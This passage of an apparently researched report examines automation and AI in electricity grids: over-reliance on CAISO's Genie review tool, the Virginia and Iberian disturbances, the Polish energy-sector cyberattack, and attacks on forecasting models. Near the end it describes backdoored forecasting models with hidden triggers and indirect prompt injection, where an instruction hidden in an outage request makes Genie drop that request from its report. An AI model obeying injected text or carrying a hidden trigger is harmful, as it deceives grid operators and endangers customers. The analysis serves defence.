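The participants were not certified grid operators, and reading a report in an office is different from watching instruments in a simulated cockpit. But outage review has the same features that caused trouble in the experiment. The tool is probably right most of the time, and a person can find its rare errors only by repeating the work it was supposed to save.

The effect on safety depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose reviewers working alone miss 20 per cent of bad requests, but catch every bad request the tool flags.

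| Share the tool misses | Share of those that reviewers also miss | Bad requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20%, because they check as carefully as before | 2% |
| 10% | 80%, because they rely on the report | 8% |
| 30% | 80%, because they rely on the report | 24% |

In the second case, over-reliance makes the result four times worse than it could be, but reviewers still do clearly better with the tool than alone. In the third, CAISO would be better off without the tool. Nobody has published either percentage for Genie, so the claim that human review makes it safe is plausible but untested.

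Time pressure can have the same effect. If managers responded to the tool's success by cutting review from 40 hours to 10, each of the 700 requests would get 51 seconds instead of 3.4 minutes. That might be enough to read a summary but not to check its sources. Dispatchers have even less time when a plant asks to start an outage during a heatwave or while another line is failing.

Staff may also lose some of their knowledge of the grid. Reading hundreds of requests every evening is tedious, but reviewers learn from it which lines are out and which repairs keep running late, and that knowledge helps when something unexpected happens. Genie's map of spare capacity gives operators information they didn't have before, so the tool could improve their overall view while weakening their grasp of details. CAISO would have to test its staff, for instance in simulated emergencies with and without the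 tool, to find out which effect is larger.

The panel's main remedies were to show operators the evidence behind each recommendation and let them override it. Both are necessary, but they depend on the reviewer suspecting a problem. Participants in the flight experiment followed the computer even though they had correct instruments.

Airport security uses a better remedy, in which some X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons into pictures of real luggage. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many of the fictional weapons they miss. CAISO could add fictional faulty requests to the review list, provided that it removed them before they reached the market software. Some should contain faults that Genie fails to flag, because only those test whether people still look for faults themselves.

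Reviewers could also check a random sample of requests before they see Genie's report. If the tool misses one bad request among 500 requests each night, a sample of 25 has a 5 per cent chance of including it. Over 60 nights, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 95 per cent, assuming reviewers recognise bad requests when they see them. At 3.4 minutes per request, the sample would take about 85 minutes a night, a small fraction of the 40 hours the whole review used to take.

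## The Virginia load loss of 2024 and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Staff who review outage requests have hours to catch a mistake, but in two recent grid disturbances automatic equipment acted within seconds, and control room staff could only deal with the results. In July 2024, data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously, and in April 2025 all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Most of the automatic equipment that official investigators describe in the two events followed fixed settings.

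### Six voltage dips in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed and caused a short circuit on a 230 kV line. Relays disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so automatic equipment usually reconnects the line after a pause. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit. The equipment at each end of the line made three attempts, and the first attempts from the two ends coincided.

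| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | Arrester failure |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | First attempt, both ends together |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | Second attempt, end A |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | Second attempt, end B |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | Third attempt, end A |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | Third attempt, end B |

During the dips, voltage in the area fell to 25–40 per cent of normal. Data centres protect their computers from this with an uninterruptible power supply, which immediately switches them to batteries or a flywheel. Battery systems normally return the load to the grid when the voltage recovers. Flywheel systems start a diesel engine, and somebody usually has to switch the load back by hand.

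Some of the data centres also counted dips. If their equipment detected three within a minute, it moved the whole load to backup power and kept it there until a person reconnected it. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a set of NERC slides. The third dip came after 15.9 seconds, and about 1,260 MW disconnected from the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

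Neither the reclosing equipment nor the counting rule malfunctioned. The dips came in three pairs. If more than a minute had separated each pair from the next, the count would never have passed two, but the line's owner would have had to wait longer to learn whether the fault had cleared. NERC now advises grid companies to consider this kind of load loss when they set up reclosing.

### Correct at each site, a problem in total

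The counting rule is reasonable for a single data centre, because repeated dips may mean that worse is coming, and batteries last only long enough to start a generator. The computers kept running, so the owner had nothing to investigate. Power Magazine noted that a data centre's event log doesn't record the effects on the grid as a problem.

Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60, which makes the average loss about 25 MW each. If each had independently had a 10 per cent chance of disconnecting during the fault, the grid would have lost about six of them, or 150 MW. The chance of losing more than 12 would have been less than 1 per cent. But all the sites were exposed to the same voltage dips and many used the same rule, so they disconnected together.

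The loss of demand left a surplus of generation, which raised frequency to 60.047 Hz before it returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose as well, for a reason that also matters in the Spanish case. A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power:

net reactive power produced = a × V² − b × I²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and a and b are constants for the line. Suppose a line produces 100 Mvar of reactive power and absorbs the same amount. If its current halves, it absorbs only 25 Mvar, and the surplus of 75 Mvar raises the voltage. In Virginia, voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and operators disconnected capacitors to lower it.

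NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level. It was concerned that engineers had planned the grid to survive the sudden loss of large power stations but not of so much demand, and that data centres were growing quickly.

A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. According to PJM's account in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a conductor came loose on another 230 kV line in the same part of Virginia, and about 3,800 MW of data centre load moved to backup power. PJM's area control error rose from −246 MW to +3,928 MW within a minute, and frequency reached 60.092 Hz.

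The 2026 event had two stages. According to preliminary figures from Dominion, the local utility, 2,970 MW of load disconnected first, which raised the voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes by telling power stations to produce less. According to PJM, the chair of its operating committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, said the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

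No mandatory standard yet specifies how large a voltage dip data centres must tolerate. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has ordered NERC to submit a first set of rules for such loads by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect requirements on voltage and frequency until 2027.

### How voltage rose in Spain

On 28 April 2025, a rise in voltage led to a cascading blackout in Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published its 472-page final report in March 2026.

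Wind and solar were supplying around 70 per cent of Spain's generation that day. In *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, Bialek (2026) counts only ten conventional power stations that were providing dynamic voltage support by adjusting their reactive power as voltage changed. Few were near the solar plants of the south-west, and stations elsewhere could not make up for this because reactive power doesn't travel far.

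Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to operate at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power proportional to output. A plant that absorbs 20 Mvar at 100 MW absorbs 10 Mvar at 50 MW and nothing after it disconnects. Because this absorption does not respond to voltage, it may fall when voltage is high and more absorption is needed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swing back and forth every 1.6 seconds, because of the controls of a renewable plant |
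| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing, about every five seconds, between distant parts of the European grid |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, small ones lose 208 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
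| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the collapse is complete |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power. Its loss also reduced the current on the transmission lines, so the lines absorbed less too. Voltage rose further, which caused more plants to disconnect.

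An invented example shows when such a loop gets out of control. Suppose that losing 100 MW raises the voltage by 1 kV, and that each 1 kV rise disconnects 50 MW. A first rise of 1 kV leads to another 0.5 kV, then 0.25 kV, and the total never exceeds 2 kV. If each 1 kV disconnects 150 MW instead, the further rises are 1.5 kV, then 2.25 kV, and they keep growing. In general, if each kilovolt disconnects g megawatts and each lost megawatt adds h kilovolts, the process dies out only when g × h is less than 1. The value of g is close to zero while voltage is well below the plants' protection settings, but it jumps when voltage reaches a level at which many plants are set to disconnect, so a grid can appear manageable a minute before it collapses.

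Spain left very little room between its voltage limit and those settings. It allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants were set to disconnect below the required level, or disconnected without the delay that would have let a short spike pass. According to Bialek, many disconnected while the transmission voltage was still under 435 kV.

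The emergency systems were built for a different kind of failure. When frequency fell, under-frequency relays in both countries disconnected blocks of customers, but this reduced the load on the lines, which raises voltage. The panel confirmed that these schemes had met their requirements but recommended redesigning them because they could not stop this kind of cascade.

The added inertia from more spinning machines would not have been enough either. In the panel's simulations with more inertia, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.

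### What the operators did

To calm the swings, Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, reconnected ten transmission lines, reduced exports to France and changed the control mode of the direct-current link. It also disconnected some reactors, which absorb reactive power, because voltage had dipped during the swings. The swings subsided, but these measures also raised voltages, which contributed to the blackout.

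The line formula explains why reconnecting lines had this effect. If two identical lines share the current that one carried before, each carries half of it. Together they absorb half as much reactive power as the single line and produce twice as much. The higher voltages stayed within the permitted range, so the operators had no warning from a limit violation.

Red Eléctrica switched its reactors by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides for the panel's press briefing, says about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff could not connect the rest in time because 22 seconds passed between the transformer trip near Granada and the loss of synchronism.

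The operators had already had a difficult morning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, including six on one southern reactor in three hours. Software that checks what would happen after the next failure typically runs every five to fifteen minutes. If operators make many changes between two runs, the latest result no longer reflects the current state of the grid.

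The panel recommends automatic control of reactors and wants renewable plants to respond to voltage on their own. Both measures add automation, but neither requires machine learning. A relay that connects a reactor at a set voltage could have acted within those 22 seconds, though it could add to the problem if its setting did not fit those of all the equipment around it.

### Who was responsible

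The panel concluded that many factors had combined to cause the blackout, and left the national authorities to determine legal responsibility. Experts from unaffected system operators led the panel, but its members also included representatives of Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

In its own report, Red Eléctrica blamed the plants for much of the blackout. According to a summary by the consultancy blog Watt-Logic, the report's main points include an oscillation caused by solar inverters, improper disconnections of wind and solar plants, and a widespread failure of power stations to provide reactive power support.

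The generating companies point to the rules and to Red Eléctrica's planning. In a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), industry associations said renewable plants were not legally allowed to help control voltage at the time. EPRI's review, funded by the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, says a southern generator chosen to support voltage had declared itself unavailable the night before. Red Eléctrica did not replace it, and the number of large units controlling voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025. EPRI says it does not assign blame.

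Many of these claims are compatible. Red Eléctrica ran the system with few stations supporting voltage, and some of those stations provided less support than they should have. The panel found that several failed its test, which required them to match the reference value for reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time, though Spanish rules set no financial penalty for this. The renewable companies have a good defence for running at a fixed power factor, because the rules required it, but a weaker one where plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand.

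### Whether a learned model played a part

NERC discussed the Virginia load loss with data centre owners and traced most of it to the counting rule. This fixed rule explains the 1,260 MW that disconnected at the third dip, about 84 per cent of the total. NERC's review doesn't mention machine learning, so it doesn't rule out a learned component. The data centres may well have been running AI models, but that computing did not control when they switched to backup power.

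The causes of the Iberian blackout listed on ENTSO-E's slides include fixed power factor, protection settings, manually switched reactors and weak support from conventional stations. None of the listed causes is a learned model, but the slides don't mention a search for one either. They are evidence about the main causes, but they don't show that all the software involved worked properly.

The Spanish government's investigators did consider a cyberattack as a possible cause of the blackout but found no evidence for it, according to *Spain’s Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control* (2025).

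A learned component could have had a role in some events that remain unexplained or undocumented. According to pv magazine, the panel could not determine why some plants had disconnected, because data were missing. EPRI noted that the reports before the final one did not document which decision-support tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or how they performed. Market schedules can cause plants to change output quickly, so trading software with a learned price forecast might have influenced some of the reductions in output before the collapse, though this is speculation. Even if it did, the same reductions ordered by a person would have raised the voltage just as much, because the plants' power factor was fixed.

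The reported causes of other recent grid failures are also conventional.

| Event | Reported cause |
|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | A relay problem disconnected a line, and nearby lines followed |
| Sri Lanka, February 2025 | Solar inverters disconnected when voltage dipped during a long fault |
| North Macedonia, May 2025 | High voltage at night disconnected transformers |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | A broken wire, an unexpected loss of generation, then overloaded lines |

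The first three descriptions come from EPRI, and the last from ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). The list is too short to show that no official report has blamed a machine learning model for a power cut.

Brazil's case comes closest to the concern about learned models. The control room's software modelled wind and solar inverters inaccurately, so operators did not know how risky the grid's condition was. About 30 million people lost power. EPRI describes this as a modelling problem and doesn't suggest that machine learning was involved, but a learned model that understated the risk could cause the same damage without issuing any commands. PJM did attribute its low forecast in December 2022 to gaps in the data behind its algorithm, although it kept its customers supplied.

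### What a learned controller might have changed

Replacing the counting rule with a learned controller would not necessarily have kept Virginia's data centres on the grid. If its reward depended only on keeping the computers running, the controller could well have learned to disconnect after repeated dips. The reward for the simulated voltage controller that moved all 17 tap changers had the same kind of gap. Copies of one trained controller at 60 sites could also react together, and engineers would find it harder to predict when than with the "three dips in a minute" rule, which NERC could learn about by asking the owners.

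ENTSO-E describes the Iberian blackout as the first of its kind, so a controller trained on European records would have had no example of such a cascade. Simulation could have supplied examples, but only if it used the plants' real protection settings. A simulator built from the official requirements would have shown plants staying connected at voltages where some actually disconnected. A controller trained in that simulator could have let the voltage rise too far, and a safety check based on the same simulator would have approved its actions.

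Bialek warns that engineers still don't fully understand the behaviour that emerges when thousands of electronically controlled devices interact. Such behaviour can emerge without the devices acquiring agency. In Spain, their combined response drove the voltage up although none was designed to produce high voltage, and in Virginia the data centres disconnected together without exchanging messages. Controllers trained with machine learning could interact in the same way, so testing each one alone would not be enough.

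These two events cannot show how often learned controllers fail, or whether they fail more often than fixed rules. Neither event is known to have involved a learned controller, and investigators studied both because something had gone badly wrong. Estimating the failure rate would require the number of learned controllers in service, the hours they run and their failures, including those that people or backup systems catch in time. New York's inventories of AI use may provide the number of controllers at its utilities, but they will not show how often those controllers fail.

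## Cyberattacks on networked grid equipment

The load loss in Virginia and the blackout in Spain and Portugal were unintentional, but on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers set out to damage wind farms, solar farms and heat-and-power plants in Poland. They got in through ordinary remote connections, and nothing in the published investigation suggests that they had to deceive a machine-learning model.

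### The attack on Poland's energy sites

CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national cyber response teams, wrote in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the same attackers hit every target that day and that their aim was destruction. The targets included a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants.

| Target | What the attackers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled equipment for remote monitoring and control | Generation continued, but local grid companies lost contact with the farms |
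| Plant supplying heat to nearly half a million customers | Stole data, then tried to wipe the plant's computers | Security software blocked the wiping program |
| Plant supplying heat to about 50,000 residents | Stopped industrial controllers | A steam turbine stopped for a short time, but customers kept their heat and electricity |

A wind or solar farm delivers its power through a substation, which the local grid company monitors and controls from a distance. Nobody works at the substation, so maintenance contractors often connect remotely too. At every affected farm, the device that managed these connections could be reached from the internet and required only a password, with no second check such as a code sent to a phone. Much of the equipment behind it still had the manufacturer's default password.

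The attackers corrupted or deleted the software on the controllers that linked the substations to the grid companies. In two cases they also disabled relays that protect the substation. CERT Polska thinks the attackers automated at least part of the damage. Where a control computer had a different password, they failed to get in and did not destroy it.

The turbines and solar panels kept producing because they did not need the link to the grid company. CERT Polska judged that the attackers could also have interrupted generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) gives a second-hand estimate of 1.2 GW for the affected sites, or about 5 per cent of national output.

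Poland's grid is synchronized with most of continental Europe, where system operators hold fast reserve for a sudden loss of 3 GW. If that network was supplying 400 GW with an inertia constant of 5 seconds, losing 1.2 GW would at first have lowered the frequency by only 0.015 Hz per second.

### A plant reached through a wind farm

Poland's prime minister said in January that the attackers had hit two heat-and-power plants, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant* (2026). CERT Polska did not publish details of the attack on the smaller plant until August, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

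The attackers started at a wind farm, whose substation had a mobile router connected to the local grid company's private data network. This network used the mobile phone system but kept its traffic separate from the public internet, and any device on it could contact any other. The attackers found a controller at the heat-and-power plant that still had its default password, and used that controller to enter the plant's control network. They explored that network for a week before stopping the controllers and locking them with a new password.

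The grid company required data between its systems and a wind farm's substation to travel over a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at the farm to reach the company's systems. The wind farm followed this rule, but no rule covered the router's maintenance connection, which the attackers used. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) warns that private networks with the same weakness were common in Poland and are widespread in other countries.

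Plant staff began restoring the controllers at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the devices and loaded backup copies of the control programs, which kept the outage short but erased the controllers' logs. Contractors were working at the plant that day, so its managers first assumed an engineer had made a mistake. They reported the event only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. Similar incidents elsewhere may be on record as ordinary faults, so counts of attacks are probably too low.

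### Who was behind it

CERT Polska found that the hijacked servers and routers used in the attack largely overlap with those of a group known as Static Tundra. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) links this group to Russia's FSB security service. The group had long shown an interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before.

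Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* instead reports that the attack was attributed to Sandworm, another Russian state-backed group. CERT Polska compared the wiping program with Sandworm's earlier tools and found some general similarities, but too few to decide whether Sandworm took part. The overlap in servers and routers is stronger evidence, though two groups could have used the same hijacked equipment.

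### Why small, remotely managed sites are exposed

A large power station has staff on site who can notice a strange command and switch to manual control. A 40 MW wind farm earns too little to pay for on-site staff, so its owner relies on remote access and on a contractor who may look after dozens of similar sites. CERT Polska understands that companies in the industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites.

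Shared passwords matter more than the number of sites. Suppose thirty 40 MW farms each have a 2 per cent chance of a break-in during a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that attackers get into three or more farms, or at least 120 MW, is only about 2 per cent. If all thirty farms use one password, which has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen, attackers have that same chance of getting into all 1,200 MW.

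This applies whether a site uses fixed rules or a learned controller, because the intruder takes over the equipment that carries out the commands. CERT Polska does not describe any of the damaged equipment as using machine learning. It mentions a language model only in connection with the attackers, who probably used one to write most of a data-wiping script. The script had no distinctive features, so it did not help identify the attackers.

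### Changing what a forecasting model sees

A learned model gives attackers another target, because they can change its output without breaking into the computer that runs it. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on models that forecast Switzerland's load. The hypothetical attacker could alter temperatures from an online weather service by at most 4 degrees Fahrenheit (2.2 degrees Celsius). The attacker knew the type of model but not its parameters, and either had a copy of the past data or could send the model a limited number of queries.

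| Forecasting model | Average error with true temperatures | Average error with altered temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 1.7% | 12.7–13.1% |
| Recurrent network | 1.6% | 9.8–11.7% |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.5% | 9.0–11.9% |

The second and third models process their inputs in time order.

Such small changes have a large effect because the attacker coordinates them. Suppose a forecast depends on 24 hourly temperatures and rises by 10 MW for each degree in any of them. Random errors of 4 degrees up or down partly cancel out and typically shift the forecast by about 200 MW. If an attacker lowers all 24 temperatures by 4 degrees, the forecast falls by 960 MW. The most harmful combination of changes is harder to find in a neural network, which is why the attacker needs past data or queries.

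Chen and colleagues then used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators. Over 70 days, attacks that lowered the forecast forced the simulated operator to cut off customers on 19 to 22 days, depending on the method. On at least 60 days, the generators could not change their output fast enough to follow the load.

These figures overstate the danger to a real grid. The simulated grid had a spinning reserve of only 3 per cent, or about 240 MW at a load of 8,000 MW, while the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. The simulation also had no staff who could notice load running above the forecast and start more generators. PJM's staff kept customers supplied despite a large forecast error in December 2022, but the unusual weather had already made them distrust the forecast. An attack in mild weather would come without that warning. Comparing two independent weather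 services could reveal the false temperatures.

In a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) added transmission line limits and gave the attacker some knowledge of the network. In simulations on the 14-bus test network, their attack caused load shedding with high probability.

Forecast errors can do more harm after a blackout, when engineers restart local networks in stages with little capacity to spare. For example, if a local generator can supply 3.2 MW and an altered forecast puts the next neighbourhood's demand at 3 MW, engineers will connect the neighbourhood. If it then draws 3.4 MW because every heater and fridge starts at once, the restart may fail. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulated a staged restart on a 123-bus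 network and found that changing a few weather inputs could make some stages of the plan impossible to carry out.

Where the model only affects a company's costs, the damage may be modest. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked price forecasts that factories use to move production to cheaper hours. One version tried to pull each forecast price towards

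target = average price − 3 × (forecast price − average price)

If the day's average price is €70 per MWh, the target is €160 for a noon price of €40 and −€20 for an evening price of €100. A factory that scheduled production using the target prices would run at the most expensive time. The direction of the error matters as well as its size, because adding €20 to every hour's price would be a large error but would not change which hours are cheapest.

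When an attacker who knew the model completely made changes small enough to escape notice, flexible production still kept about 90 per cent of its financial advantage over running at a steady rate. The false prices could not change the physical constraints that the factory's schedule had to obey.

### Corrupted training data, suppliers and hidden instructions

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates such attacks by raising a random share of past load readings by a fixed percentage. If the attacker raises a fifth of the readings by 10 per cent, the average rises by 2 per cent, and a simple model fitted to them will tend to forecast load about 2 per cent too high.

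Engineers could find that error by comparing forecasts with real load. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack that is harder to detect, on forecasts for solar panels and other small generators. The corrupted model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its recent inputs, then produces a forecast the attacker chose in advance. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the attack if the pattern never appeared in the test data.

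A compromised supplier could affect many customers at once. An intruder who controlled a platform such as Kraken or Tesla's Autobidder could probably send harmful commands directly, without altering its learned forecasts. Corrupting a forecasting model would work more slowly but might be harder to detect.

Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a text they are reading. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) separates direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the model, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides the instruction in a document, web page or record that the model reads later.

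An instruction hidden in an outage request (a prompt injection) might cause CAISO's tool, Genie, to leave that request out of its nightly report, though a reviewer could still notice the omission. No public test seems to show whether this would work. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of cyberattacks by AI agents, mentions concern about prompt injection as a possible attack on control-room assistants.

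The attacks on grid forecasts and training data have so far worked in simulations, but there seems to be no confirmed public case of one disrupting a working grid, and the Polish attackers gained access by an easier method.

### Hijacked household devices

Household devices could give an attacker control of demand instead of generation. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulates an attacker who hijacks internet-connected air conditioners and heaters and switches them on together. On a model of Poland's grid at its 2008 summer peak, a sudden 1 per cent rise in demand overloaded one line after another and cut supply to 86 per cent of the load. To cause that rise, the attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners, each adding roughly 1 kW.

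Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) with a simulation of a North American regional network that had more than 5,000 buses and represented protective equipment in greater detail. Some attacks split the network or caused relays to disconnect some customers, but the protections prevented a complete blackout in a wide range of attacks.

The reply makes a quick national collapse look less likely, but it is based on a different network, so it doesn't directly refute the Polish result. In the reply, a controlled power cut also counts as a success for the protections. If hijacked devices raise demand by 5 per cent, relays can restore the balance by disconnecting about 5 per cent of the load, but the customers on those lines still lose power.

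The protections also have to suit the kind of failure. If an attack disturbed voltage as well as frequency, relays that cut off customers could worsen the disturbance, as they did in the Iberian blackout.

Neither study's attack requires the devices to use machine learning. Since then, the number of devices that a single company controls has grown. A quarter of a million car chargers at 7 kW each could draw 1.75 GW, more than eight times as much as the 210,000 air conditioners, and an intruder might reach them through one company's platform instead of breaking into each. Britain's random-delay rule for chargers would slow such an attack, unless the intruder could imitate one of the fast response services that the rule exempts.

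### Remotely managed solar inverters

The farms in the Polish attack each had a substation and a remote-access device that somebody could have secured, but a household solar system usually has neither. Its inverter often connects to the manufacturer's online service, which monitors the inverter, updates its software and can change its settings. On a sunny day, 600,000 inverters producing 5 kW each deliver 3 GW, which equals the sudden loss that continental Europe holds reserves to cover.

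The engineering consultancy DNV warned in *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), written for the trade association SolarPower Europe, that an attack on 3 GW of solar capacity could significantly affect Europe's grid. It found that more than a dozen manufacturers, both Western and non-Western, could control well over that amount.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication equipment in some Chinese-made inverters. Such equipment could bypass the owner's firewalls. The sources were anonymous and Reuters could not establish how many inverters were affected, so the report is a reason to inspect devices but weak evidence of a plan to sabotage them. Reuters also reported that someone in China had switched off inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between two suppliers. If that account is right,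 remote shutdown is possible in practice.

Lithuania has passed a law banning remote access from China to solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW. Nearly all household systems are smaller than that, so the law doesn't cover them. Restrictions based on nationality also don't protect against an intruder who breaks into a European manufacturer's service.

Besides switching inverters off, an intruder could alter the voltage settings on many of them. This might have no effect until the next disturbance, when they would all disconnect too early, as some Spanish plants did.

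### Defences

Most of the best defences against these attacks are ordinary security measures. CERT Polska advises companies to change default passwords, stop devices on a private mobile network from contacting each other, and trust that network no more than the internet if someone else controls it. A plant's control network should accept only the few connections it needs.

A fixed local limit can reduce the damage after an intruder gets in. Suppose each of thirty 40 MW solar farms has a separate controller that lets output change by at most 4 MW a minute, whatever command arrives. An intruder who orders all the farms to stop then removes 120 MW a minute instead of 1,200 MW at once, which leaves time for five-minute dispatch to bring in other plants. The limit must be stored where the intruder can't change it. In Poland the attackers could replace the controllers' software, which would have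 erased any limit stored in it. The limit also wouldn't help against someone who can open the farm's circuit breaker.

If a local limit makes a battery change its power output slowly, the battery can't stop a fast fall in grid frequency. One solution is to let the battery respond quickly to the frequency it measures itself, but slowly to outside commands.

Manual fallback worked at the smaller Polish plant because it had staff on site and backup copies of its control programs. Crews can also visit 30 substations within days, but they cannot visit 600,000 roofs, so household inverters need to return to safe settings automatically when the remote service fails or behaves abnormally.

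The main official advice on learned models is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries, and published it on 3 December 2025, 26 days before the Polish attack. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether to use it in operational technology at all, govern and test it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

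CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system, instead of giving the system standing access to the network. A system that forecasts load or reviews outages can work this way, and an intruder who took it over would not gain a path to the equipment. CISA also advises owners to ask suppliers where AI is built into a product, whether it can run without a constant internet connection, and how to turn it off.

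The agencies consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions. They advise owners to limit active control by AI when no person is involved, because a problem can grow before staff notice it. They also advise owners to define in advance when a system must return to conventional automation or manual control.

All of this is voluntary, and the advice about human involvement is hard to apply to systems that act too often for a person to approve each action, such as Australian bidding software and Octopus's car charging. The handover rule is more practical for these systems. For example, an owner could make a battery return to a fixed schedule whenever the price forecast differs from a second source by more than a set amount. An attacker using forged data would then have to falsify both sources, but the owner would still need a separate defence against stolen passwords.

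## Who makes the decision in each case, and whether any system is an agent

An owner has to know what a system does by itself before deciding how closely people should supervise it. The answers to the five questions about learning, output, approval, limits and override provide this information for nine systems.

| System | What is learned | Output | What it changes without approval | What limits it | Who can override it, and when |
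|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic generation control | Nothing | Commands every few seconds | Output of many generators | Each generator's limits | Control-room staff, by suspending it |
| PJM's load forecast | Models of load | A number | Nothing directly | Reserve, later market runs | Staff, before anyone relies on it |
| ERCOT's dispatch | Nothing in the calculation itself | Output levels every five minutes | Output of power stations and batteries | Plant and line limits | Control-room staff, by direct instruction |
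| Battery bidding (Autobidder) | Price and load forecasts | Bids | The battery's output, if the market accepts the bid | The battery's size, market rules, central dispatch | The owner's trader, if one is on duty |
| Octopus car charging | Probably drivers' habits | Start and stop commands | Charging of a very large fleet | Drivers' deadlines, charger power | The driver, by boosting or unplugging |
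| Google's cooling controller | Predictions of energy use | Equipment settings | Cooling in a data centre | Checks in the cloud and on site | Staff, at any time |
| Grid Mind in Jiangsu | The whole policy | Recommended voltages | Apparently nothing | A power flow check | Staff, before each action |
| Genie at CAISO | Language models | Reports, answers, alerts | No equipment (access to records is not public) | Its permissions | Reviewers, usually hours ahead |
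| Virginia data centres' dip counter | Nothing known | A switch to backup power | A site's whole load | A fixed count | Nobody in time, and staff reconnect by hand |

The systems that rely most on machine learning have the least control over equipment. Grid Mind's output comes from a trained neural network and Genie's from language models, but neither is known to control any equipment. Automatic generation control and dispatch adjust thousands of megawatts of generation without machine learning. Battery bidding, car charging and cooling fall in between, because their software combines learned predictions with a search for the best action and then carries out that action.

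Companies have mostly chosen to keep machine learning in an advisory role. ERCOT describes machine learning in real-time operation as decision support that gives its operators insights and recommendations. *AI for the Grid*, published by the Washington research organisation CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 23 per cent of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations such as load forecasting, and 70 per cent for asset management and planning. The operators preferred to keep software advisory for critical decisions. MISO has used neural networks for load forecasting since 2013, so CSIS's conclusion that AI tools in the electricity sector remain at the pilot stage is too broad.

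### Decisions that people made in advance

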